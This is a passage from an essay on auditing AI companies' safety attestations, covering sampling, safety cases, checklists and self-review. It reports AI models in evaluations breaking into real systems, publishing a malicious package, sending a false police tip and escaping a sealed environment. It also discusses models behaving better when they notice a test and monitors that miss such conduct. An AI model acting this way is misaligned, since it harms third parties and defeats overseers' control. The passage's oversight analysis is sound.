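The instances are "potential" because they are auditors' findings, not rulings against the employers. One company can also have several instances, so the count doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. But even if half the auditors' findings were wrong, the department would still have missed most of the problems.

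The department also relied heavily on complaints, but it had received only two about these tools. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, operators failed to route 75% of them correctly. A candidate who never receives the required notice may also not know to complain, so there could be few complaints even if violations were widespread.

Omissions are hard to find here for the same reason as a fifteenth evaluation at Larkfield. An employer with no published audit might be breaking the law, or it might not use a tool that the law covers. Its website can't show which is true, but records of the software it bought and how recruiters used it might. The law requires published documents, which should be much easier to check than the internal records behind an AI sign-off. If a public agency can miss this much in published material, a regulator's report of few violations among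 AI developers would mean little unless the regulator also explained how it had looked for them.

### Four kinds of information source

Homewood and colleagues divide the sources for a compliance review into four kinds, from descriptions of how a company intends to govern itself to data from the systems it runs. The last column of this table applies them to Larkfield.

| Source | Examples | What it could reveal |
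|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, system cards, managers' signed statements | Whether Brandt had the authority to approve the release |
| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails, request tickets | Whether a rule on second reviews existed, and when Moreau sent Adeyemi the results |
| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, message threads, walkthroughs | Whether reviewers usually read the results or wait for a summary |
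| Technical | Evaluation results, system logs, monitoring tools, the reviewer's own tests | Whether all 14 evaluations finished on build 7 |

Larkfield's attestation is a structural source, because it is a manager's signed statement. A reviewer who used only structural sources would be comparing it with board minutes and a system card, which probably repeat what Moreau wrote. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that structural sources alone give limited assurance and may miss gaps between the rules and daily practice. They still include this kind of review as a "minimalist" option because it is cheap and exposes few secrets. Their more ambitious version adds procedural documents and staff interviews, and the comprehensive one uses all four kinds of source.

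Technical access gives the strongest evidence and creates the greatest security risk. Homewood and colleagues mention an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a cloud security compliance review and later exploited it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One. AI companies therefore have good reason to restrict what reviewers see, though they could also use security as an excuse. Possible compromises include letting reviewers read files only on the company's premises and logging every file they open. For many of Larkfield's entries, a reviewer needs only the run logs, not the model's weights, which are the numbers a thief would need to copy the model.

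Reviewers had very different access in two recent METR reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who have only the report can look for contradictions and weak arguments, but they can't tell whether its numbers match the data.

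Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. The two reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them doesn't show that greater access caused the disagreement.

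A reviewer with greater access may see evidence that the public doesn't. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the main conclusions are public, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's word, although METR itself had data to check the company's claims against.

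### Staff interviews and self-censorship

Interviews can reveal things that nobody recorded. An engineer might explain that the team always marks an evaluation complete when it starts, to make the project schedule look tidy. Hospital staff in Ontario were similarly frank with researchers about their surgical checklists. Homewood and colleagues also cite evidence that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they haven't shared with senior managers.

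Employees also have reasons to keep quiet, which Homewood and colleagues group as psychological, organisational and legal. The psychological reasons include fear of retaliation and a belief that speaking up won't change anything. The organisational ones include high pay and a culture of silence, and the legal ones include confidentiality agreements and the worry that an admission could make the company liable in court. Homewood and colleagues add, citing Balafoutas and colleagues, that employees may act dishonestly as a group when they share the reward. A product launch that raises the value of everyone's shares could have this effect.

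Shared incentives make agreement between employees less informative. Suppose eight engineers know that an evaluation never finished, and each has a 20% chance of telling the auditor. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. If they follow an unspoken rule that either all of them talk or none do, the chance is 20%. An auditor who hears the same reassuring story from all eight may therefore have little more evidence than after hearing it from one.

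Private interviews and anonymous surveys reduce the fear of retaliation, although anonymity offers little protection if only three people ran the tests. Managers can explain in writing what confidentiality agreements allow employees to tell a reviewer. Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance. These seem riskier, because a bonus that depends on what staff report would reward them for ticking boxes. Bonuses for results that a reviewer has corroborated, or for reporting problems early, would be safer.

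It also helps to ask staff for an account of what happened. An auditor can compare the answer to "What happened when the fourth evaluation ran?" with the logs and with a colleague's separate account, whereas it is easy to just say yes to "Did you follow the procedure?" Auditors could also read staff messages, but Homewood and colleagues warn that employees who expect this may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace.

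### How many items to check

An auditor who can't check everything can check a random sample. Suppose a share *r* of all the items have a certain fault. The chance that one randomly chosen item is sound is 1 − *r*, and the chance that *n* items are all sound is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To be confident of finding at least one faulty item, the auditor makes that second chance small enough, which gives

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − rate),

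where ln is the natural logarithm. For 95% confidence of catching a fault that is present in 5% of items, n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95), or about 58.4. The auditor rounds up to 59.

| Share of items with the fault | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |

Faults at an AI company can be common enough to show up in a small sample. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an April freeze on changes to the environments, or simulated tasks, that the company uses to train its models. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of these environments for problems such as broken tasks, misconfigurations and ways for a model to cheat. At a rate of 10%, a random sample of 29 environments would have about a 95% chance of including at least one with a problem.

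The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every fault in the sample. When 5% of items have faults, an auditor who overlooks one in five will detect faults in only 4% of items, and needs to check 74 items instead of 59. The sample also has to be random. The calculation doesn't apply if Moreau picks the files, even honestly, because the tidiest files are usually the easiest to find.

Finding no instances of a fault in a sample limits how common the fault is likely to be, but doesn't rule it out. An auditor who checks 59 items and finds none with the fault can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of all items have it. Among 100,000 items, almost 5,000 could still have it.

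Sampling also makes little sense for short lists. If one of Larkfield's 14 evaluations is incomplete, checking seven gives a 50% chance of finding it and checking 13 gives 93%, so the auditor should check all 14. Homewood and colleagues describe a reviewer testing a random set of controls for each safety objective, and their invented example has five controls for one objective. If one of those five were broken, testing two at random would miss it 60% of the time.

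### The open connection in Anthropic's tests

Larkfield's entry 5, the isolated test environment, has a close parallel at Anthropic. In some of the company's cybersecurity tests, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of text. In several of these tests, the model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, disclosed that this was false. The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

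Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by July 24. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

Four of the six runs involved a real company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name. The model extracted login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it. In the remaining run, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

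The false statement looks like an honest mistake. An open connection spoiled the test and exposed both companies to blame, so neither had an obvious reason to hide one. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration before the July review. If asked before then whether the machines were isolated, staff at either company would probably have sincerely said yes.

The claim that nobody knew rests mainly on Anthropic's own account. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the explanation to Anthropic, so it isn't independent corroboration. Better evidence could come from Irregular's configuration records, messages between the two companies and the affected organisations' server logs. What Anthropic admits is fairly credible because it is so embarrassing, but its account of how far the problem extended is less so.

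On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, a single run from January 2026, which its first search in July had missed. That search had relied on an AI agent and overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The first list of runs was incomplete, so even a perfect check of all 141,006 would have missed any run left off it.

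The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the search works, because a search that missed 30% of incidents would still have about a 24% chance of finding them all. That chance would be higher if the staff had designed the search with those four in mind.

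Finding no other incidents of "similar or worse severity" also doesn't rule out less severe ones. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that in October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on live websites. One model had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police, whose system flagged it as spam. These cases don't necessarily contradict the September statement, but they show why an auditor should ask what a search was meant to find before relying on a result of "none".

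The September post also corrected an explanation from July. Anthropic had written that the models attacked real systems because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, as they often wrote in their reasoning. It later concluded that this reasoning didn't justify such strong claims. In follow-up experiments on Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the package, staff made it clearer that the environment was real, and the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. One type of monitoring software would also have missed this incident, because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Records of the model's network connections would have been better evidence of whether the environment was real.

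METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. The agreement covers an initial eight weeks and gives METR wide access to transcripts. It also lets employees share confidential information, which removes one of the legal reasons they might censor themselves. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. Its November reports on Anthropic's AI research are from a separate project, according to The Indian Express.

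### A sample of runs or a test of the connection

Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, sometimes as they ran, but it had generally only done automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

A small sample would almost certainly have missed the break-ins. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If an auditor had drawn 59 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been about 59 × 6 / 141,006, or 0.25%. The auditor would have needed about 55,400 runs for a 95% chance. (The formula above gives about 70,400, because it ignores the fact that each run the auditor checks leaves fewer unchecked.)

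However, the auditor in this example should be checking whether the entry "no internet access" is true, rather than looking only for break-ins. An open connection makes the entry false even if the model never uses it. Many more than six runs may have had an open connection, though Anthropic hasn't published a count. All four known incidents also involved environments from the same partner, so an auditor who checked each partner's environments separately would have had a much better chance of finding one than an auditor who drew runs at random from all of them.

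Testing the network connection directly is even simpler. Before the evaluation starts, an engineer runs a short program on each test machine to try to reach several outside addresses, including a website and a software registry. Every attempt should fail. The engineer also runs the program on a machine known to be online, where the attempts should succeed, because a broken program would report failure everywhere. This takes minutes and doesn't require anyone to read a transcript or guess what a model believed. It would very probably have exposed the open connection at Irregular before the first run.

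A single test before the runs start can't support the word "throughout" in Larkfield's entry 5, because somebody might change the settings on the third day. The engineer should repeat the test after every change and log network traffic during the runs. Anthropic now asks outside partners that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the configuration before every evaluation and monitor network activity continuously. It also wants instructions to tell models not to use the internet, instead of assuring them that they have no access. An instruction can't turn out to be false the way that assurance can, though a model may still disobey it.

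The connection test can show that nobody left an obvious path open, but not that a model couldn't create one, which is a limit that matters for more capable models. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, which a program that tried a few addresses beforehand would not have detected. Anthropic therefore also asks partners to have the model itself try to escape before the real evaluation begins, under close supervision and ideally inside a second isolated environment.

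## What a truthful form still cannot show

Suppose Larkfield corrects the dates on its form, and an auditor checks every entry against the records and finds nothing wrong. All 14 evaluations ran to completion on build 7, the test machines were offline all week, Adeyemi read every result in time, and nobody left anything out. It would be natural to conclude that the model is safe to release, but this doesn't follow from the entries alone. Form-based assurance, which is confidence that rests on completed documents and not on inspection of the work or the system, also needs four premises:

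1. The form contains the right questions.
2. Each answer has only one meaning.
3. What was true at signing is still true.
4. Carrying out the steps makes the system safe.

Moreau's honesty can't guarantee any of these. If even one is false, a completely truthful form can accompany a dangerous model.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, had led the official inquiry, and his report, the Nimrod Review, came out in October 2009.

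The aircraft already had a safety case, a documented argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers preparing one usually list the hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, and show what they have done about it. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared most of the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes the Review's finding that the safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers. BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

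Those labels were accurate, since BAE hadn't finished dealing with the hazards. Yet the ministry accepted the safety case as complete. If a form had asked only whether the contractor had delivered a safety case, the truthful answer would have been "Yes", even though nobody had shown that every hazard was under control.

The Nimrod safety case is an imperfect example of a truthful form because it contained many factual errors, and the Review criticised BAE for giving its customer a misleading impression of how much work it had finished. But correcting these errors would still have left a long list of open hazards that nobody had to resolve before the aircraft flew.

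The people involved tolerated this because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, as Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes from the report. A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts the Review's point that, judged only on past incidents, the Challenger space shuttle and the Piper Alpha oil platform could both have been considered safe the day before they were destroyed. The Nimrod had also changed over those 30 years, for example when the RAF permanently fitted in-flight refuelling equipment, so its early flights were evidence about a somewhat different aircraft. An AI company makes a similar assumption if it treats the uneventful release of its last model as evidence that a newer, more capable one is safe.

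The best defence of safety cases is that better questions would have worked. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the documents, but make them shorter, call them "Risk Cases" and have them written by people who knew the equipment. Human Factors 101 explains that it is hard to show that a complex system is completely safe, so it is better to argue that engineers have identified the hazards and controlled the risks. A careful author could also avoid several of the faults Haddon-Cave listed, such as excessive length, obscure language and a failure to concentrate on major hazards. This defence is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Sujan (2016) notes that several industries accept safety cases as a way to demonstrate disciplined risk management, but also cites studies that found little evidence that they are effective as a tool for regulators.

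### Questions missing from Larkfield's form

Entry 7 on Larkfield's form covers safeguards "in the release version". Moreau's "Yes" would still be true even if Larkfield's staff had used the model without those safeguards for weeks before the release. This gap may be common. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies often haven't deployed safeguards on the models they use internally.

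An auditor can look for missing questions by taking a real incident and asking whether a truthful form would have looked different beforehand. For instance, before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July, staff could in good faith have answered "Yes" when asked whether the environment was isolated. None of Larkfield's 12 entries covers what staff would do if a model got out.

Adding a question is easy once somebody has thought of it, but each one takes time to answer. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe. Instead of adding many specific questions, Larkfield could add one open question about risks the form doesn't cover. A thoughtful engineer might use it to report something important, though after a few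 releases most answers would probably be "None".

### Guidelight's grades for containment plans

In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices at AI developers, graded five companies on their readiness for a model that tries to escape human control. Inc. Russia reports that Guidelight looked above all for a containment plan that sets out in advance what permissions staff would take away from the model, who could keep working with it and when they would have to shut it down.

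According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), the grades were based on six practices from Guidelight's own standard and used only public material. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5. It had no formal public plan for future incidents, but it had paused work several times after safety incidents and described what had to happen before the work resumed. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, below Google and xAI.

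Three of the companies responded. Google said the grades didn't reflect all its safety measures, but it didn't answer when asked whether it had an unpublished plan. OpenAI said it had a process for restricting a model's permissions, pausing its work or taking it offline, and that it had used this process. Meta declined to say whether it had an internal plan and pointed to its existing risk framework.

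The companies are right that published documents aren't the same as practice. As Assodigitale points out, the grades don't establish that a company without a public plan has no plan. Equally, a published plan doesn't show that the engineer on duty overnight could carry it out. OpenAI's record of pausing work is better evidence than a plan, but rewarding such a record is a problem because a company can only build one by having incidents.

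Such grades also depend heavily on the questions the graders choose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also used mostly public documents, and it gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of nine companies. Its seven reviewers considered 37 indicators in six categories, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Anthropic topped one ranking in July and was near the bottom of another in August. Both results could be fair, because a company can do well across many subjects and still publish little about one kind of emergency. Neither organisation inspected the companies' systems, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* states this about the July index.

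Companies may also have a legal reason to publish so little. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, suggested in response to Guidelight's findings that a company could face false-advertising claims if it made very specific public commitments and failed to keep them.

### Commitments too vague to break

A company with Li's worry doesn't have to stay silent, because it can make a promise that it could hardly break. Homewood and colleagues identify this as a problem for compliance reviews, since some commitments in safety frameworks are too vague for a reviewer to say whether the company kept them. Larkfield's framework could express one promise in three ways:

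| Commitment | What would break it |
|---|---|
| "We apply appropriate safeguards before deployment" | Nothing definite |
| "Before deployment, we test our filter on harmful requests" | The company ran no test |
| "Before deployment, our filter blocks at least 95% of the 1,000 harmful requests on a fixed list" | The filter blocked 949 requests or fewer |

Under the first version, Brandt could release the model with a strong filter, a weak filter or just a warning in the terms of use, and could defend answering "None" in entry 10 ("Departures from the safety framework") each time. Under the last version, entry 10 has a clear answer, although the requests on the list may be too easy to block, which would be a matter for an adequacy review.

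Real frameworks often resemble the first version. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They don't measure vagueness alone, since a precise framework could also score badly by leaving subjects out. But the assessment found that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments.

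Some vagueness is defensible because testing methods change quickly. A fixed list of 1,000 requests would also lose its value if the requests leaked into the model's training data, and engineers might tune the filter to that list and neglect other requests. Many laws use broad terms such as "reasonable care" for similar reasons.

"Reasonable care" has acquired a meaning because judges with no stake in the outcome have applied it to thousands of cases. A safety framework has no such history, and the company that wrote it is usually the first to interpret it, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex.

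Larkfield could keep a broad rule in its framework and, before testing each model, write down how it will interpret that rule and which result would count as a failure. The auditor would then have a specific, dated criterion to check. If Larkfield hasn't done this, the auditor can separately ask Moreau and the engineer who ran the tests what result would have led them to answer "No" in entry 7. If neither can think of one, their "Yes" contains very little information. If they name different results, they interpret the entry differently, and Brandt may have approved the release based on yet another interpretation.

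### Approvals that go out of date

Larkfield's form describes the model on November 9. Suppose customers then complain that the filter blocks harmless chemistry questions, and engineers loosen it on November 20. Entry 7 is still true of the model on November 9, but a customer who reads it in December will probably think it describes the model they are using.

The build number wouldn't reveal this change. Engineers can alter a model's instructions, filter, tools or computing time per question without changing the model itself. Events outside the company matter too. For example, somebody could publish a new way to get past the safeguards.

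Small changes add up. Suppose Larkfield makes 40 changes in three months, each with an independent 1% chance of making an important entry out of date. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, even though every engineer could correctly think that their own change was very unlikely to matter.

The rules behind a form can change as well. Axios reported in July that AI companies had retreated from earlier safety pledges. A company that weakens its framework in the spring can truthfully state, both before and after the change, that it follows the framework. Outside grades also go out of date. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index on June 3, eWeek notes, so later changes at the companies didn't affect the grades.

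One remedy is to make findings lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Some of Larkfield's entries concern past events and can never become false, such as the completion of 14 evaluations on build 7. But they stop being a good reason to trust the model once customers are using something else. The company could record the assumption behind each entry when Moreau signs the form:

| Entry | Assumption | What would end it |
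|---|---|---|
| 4. All evaluations used build 7 | Customers get build 7 | Further training, or a new build |
| 6. No capability threshold reached | The tests brought out the most the model can do | A new tool or technique that raises its scores sharply |
| 7. Safeguards on and tested | The settings are the same, and nobody knows a way around them | A looser filter, or a published bypass |
| 9. No open safety issues | Nobody has reported a new one | The first new report |

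Software can alert Brandt to a new build or a changed setting. It can't easily detect that an outsider has found a technique that makes the model more capable, so Larkfield would need to make somebody responsible for looking for such techniques.

If every change to a menu cancelled the approval, Larkfield would constantly be repeating tests, or staff would learn to ignore the alerts. California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report only for a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but the company makes the first decision about what counts as substantial. Larkfield could sort the common kinds of change in advance and attach a short list of tests to each. For example, a looser filter would require a new safeguard test but not a repeat of all 14 evaluations. A large, unexpected jump in a test score, like the one behind the dispute over Google's Deep Think, would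 be a sensible reason to repeat more of the evaluations.

### Surgical checklists and patients' deaths

Surgery is the easiest place to test the premise that carrying out the steps makes a system safe, because researchers can count deaths. Two large studies of surgical checklists had very different results.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared data on one group of patients before the World Health Organization's checklist was introduced with the same data on a second group afterward. The patients were at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used health records from 101 hospitals, all of which the province had pushed to adopt a checklist, to compare the three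 months before each hospital's adoption with the three months after.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

(Urbach and colleagues adjusted the Ontario figures for differences between patients.)

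Deaths fell by almost half in the eight hospitals and by about 8% in Ontario, where the change could easily be due to chance. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. They make a reduction by half in the Ontario hospitals very unlikely, but they don't show that the checklist was useless.

The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that hospital staff probably hadn't really used the checklist. This is plausible, because Ontario staff interviewed by Gagliardi and colleagues described recording unfinished checklists as complete. If Leape was right, the study is mainly evidence about unsupported entries, and we can learn little from it about what happens when the forms are true.

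Another possibility is that the eight-hospital study exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements during the same months could have contributed to the fall in deaths, and staff may have taken more care because they knew about the study. Haynes and colleagues also tracked six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%, which seems a modest change to explain such a large fall in deaths. However, better communication may have helped in ways the six measures didn't capture.

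The eight hospitals in the earlier study also had local teams to introduce the checklist and train staff, while many Ontario hospitals had less support. Ontario had less room for improvement because its death rate was already low. In the earlier study's four wealthier hospitals, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could also have been due to chance.

A randomised trial helps to separate these explanations. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues randomised the order in which surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which again could have been chance. Randomisation makes other improvements a less likely cause of the fall in complications, so the checklist probably does help when teams use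 it properly. A hospital that just makes the form compulsory shouldn't count on the same benefit.

This applies only partly to AI. Surgical teams use their checklist during the operation, when it can still remind somebody to give an antibiotic, but Moreau fills in most of Larkfield's form after the tests are over. Also, nobody can compare 200,000 AI releases with and without a form. For an AI model, the premise depends mostly on whether the tests behind the entries predict how the model will behave in use.

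### What "assessment passed" can mean

Suppose Larkfield adds an entry that reads "Alignment assessment: passed". An alignment assessment looks for signs of misalignment. Readers could understand the entry in at least three ways:

- The evaluators ran all the planned scenarios and saw no serious misbehaviour.
- The evaluators weighed all their evidence and judged the remaining risk acceptable.
- The model won't seriously misbehave when customers use it.

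An auditor can confirm the first reading from the test logs and ask for the reasoning behind the second. Most readers care about the third, but an auditor cannot confirm it from any log made before the release.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes alignment evaluations as "still nascent". A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, while an alignment evaluation has to determine whether it will misbehave when given the opportunity, which the institute calls a significantly harder scientific problem. The institute has tried some of its methods on three Anthropic models, mainly in simulated scenarios. A capable model may notice that a scenario is artificial and behave better than it would in real use.

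The value of a pass depends on how often the assessment would catch a misaligned model, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerously misaligned and that the assessment wrongly fails 10% of the 900 sound ones, so 810 sound models pass.

| Share of misaligned models that the assessment catches | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is misaligned |
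|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.8% |
| 10% | 90 | 10% |

In the last row, the assessment fails misaligned and sound models equally often, so a pass leaves the chance of misalignment at its initial 10%. The entry on the form would be the same and equally truthful in all three rows.

Researchers can estimate the detection rate by training a fault into a model and asking assessors who don't know about it to find it. This is probably the best available method, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose unintentionally during training. A high detection rate in such an exercise would therefore be encouraging, but the rate for real faults could still be lower.

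Assessments can also make a model look worse than it is. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains that many of the most alarming examples of misaligned behaviour come from experiments in which researchers gave a model conflicting instructions, threatened to shut it down or offered it a way to avoid oversight. A model that fails under these staged conditions won't necessarily fail in ordinary use.

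A long report doesn't always make "passed" easier to interpret. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist describes reading 120 pages of a developer's statistics and methods and finding that the best defence of the conclusions was that the company might have had other reasons it hadn't mentioned. nostalgebraist was inclined to trust the company about this unreported evidence. That may be fair, but an auditor who does the same should record the finding as a judgement by the company's experts, not as a test result.

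In a talk titled *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, an OpenAI safety researcher suggested evaluating the process that produces a very capable model, because the model itself is so hard to evaluate directly. He proposes running that process in varied simulations and counting how often the resulting models fail by specific criteria. This could give "passed" a more definite meaning, such as a failure rate below 1% across the simulations. According to the talk's summary, designing the simulations and meeting their computing needs would be difficult. The rate would apply to real use only if the simulations resembled it closely enough.

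### The case for forms

The surgical trials suggest that a checklist can still help people remember steps they already know they should take. An engineer with 14 evaluations to run in a week could easily forget one, and a list on the wall would be a simple reminder. It would help even if nobody read the completed form.

A form also assigns responsibility. If Brandt has to sign before a release, Brandt can't later claim to have assumed someone else was in charge of the decision. Knowing this, Brandt may ask Moreau a few more questions, or may treat Moreau's signature as a substitute for asking.

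The strongest argument for written sign-offs is that they can later be proven false. The instructions in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests stated that the model had no internet access, which could be checked against what the machines had done. The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI because OpenAI had published a framework and system cards. If companies released models without writing anything down, critics would have much less to challenge, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements would have little to apply to.

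This benefit depends on precise wording, which fear of a lawsuit discourages. "Safeguards on and tested: Yes" is hard to disprove. Larkfield could instead write, "On November 8, filter version 12 blocked 971 of the 1,000 requests on list C. This result lapses if we change the filter." An auditor could repeat that test in an afternoon, and a critic who obtained list C could argue that it contains the wrong requests.

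## Attestations written by the people whose work they certify

Even a precise entry about the filter would have a weakness, because Moreau would write it and Moreau's team ran the test. This is self-review, which means judging work that one did or has a stake in. It happens at three levels at Larkfield. An engineer runs an evaluation and marks it complete on her own checklist. Moreau's team collects the checklists and certifies the release. Larkfield then publishes a system card and tells the state of California that it followed its safety framework.

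The levels differ in who could catch a mistake. A colleague can rerun the engineer's test in an afternoon. People in other departments read Moreau's form, but they would have to neglect their own work to question it. When Larkfield certifies itself, everyone who has seen the evidence works for Larkfield. Ten signatures can look like ten checks even if all ten signers want the same launch to succeed.

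Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that companies "grading their own homework" have a chequered record in many industries. They propose levels of assurance for AI audits, with the level rising as the auditor relies less on what the company says. On that scale, a system card with no outside check wouldn't count as an audit.

### When a signer's word is worth little

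The argument against relying on self-review is that the signer gains from approval, controls the evidence, and has the same blind spots when reviewing the work as when doing it. If all three are true, the signer would write much the same statement whether the work was good or bad, so readers would learn almost nothing from it.

The gain is obvious for Brandt, who runs deployment and presumably has a launch date to meet. It is less obvious for the engineer, who may enjoy finding a fault and would be embarrassed if a customer found it first. A company can even gain from admitting a problem, because investors can sue over a risk it failed to disclose when, for instance, it sold shares to the public. An auditor should therefore ask what would happen to this particular signer after a "No".

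Who controls the evidence depends on where the company stores it. If the test software sends its output to storage that only another team can alter, the engineer can misreport a result but can't change the stored output. Larkfield as a whole nearly always controls the evidence, because it decides what outsiders see.

Honest people can also miss errors in their own work. Suppose the engineer's scoring program counts blank answers as refusals, so a crashed test makes the model look very safe. If she checks the score with the same program, she gets the same wrong answer. METR's randomised trial from early 2025 shows how far honest people can misjudge their own work. Sixteen experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on some and forbidden on others. They had little reason to lie, but afterwards they estimated that the tools had made them about 20% faster, when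 the tools had actually made them 19% slower. The tools are now long out of date, so the trial isn't evidence about how useful AI is today.

However, insiders usually know the most. METR's investigation of Anthropic's research this autumn is an example. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had been steady apart from one jump, but including Anthropic's unreleased models made that argument untenable. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, thezvi writes, although people inside the companies had been describing one.

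Insiders can also find problems that outsiders don't know to look for. Anthropic's staff found the break-ins that happened during its cybersecurity tests by searching their own transcripts, which nobody outside the company could have done. A process that excluded the people who did the work would lose most of what they know. It seems better to have them report what happened and let somebody with less at stake decide whether it was good enough.

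### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's own staff have both supplied evidence about its models and judged that evidence. The company's safety framework sets thresholds for how much of AI research a model can do, and Anthropic used to rely largely on automated tests to check whether a model had reached them. Newer models got nearly perfect scores on most of these tests, so the tests stopped being informative. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 had already included an "internal model use survey", and for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a survey became the main evidence.

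METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* made the details public. Sixteen employees took part. The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

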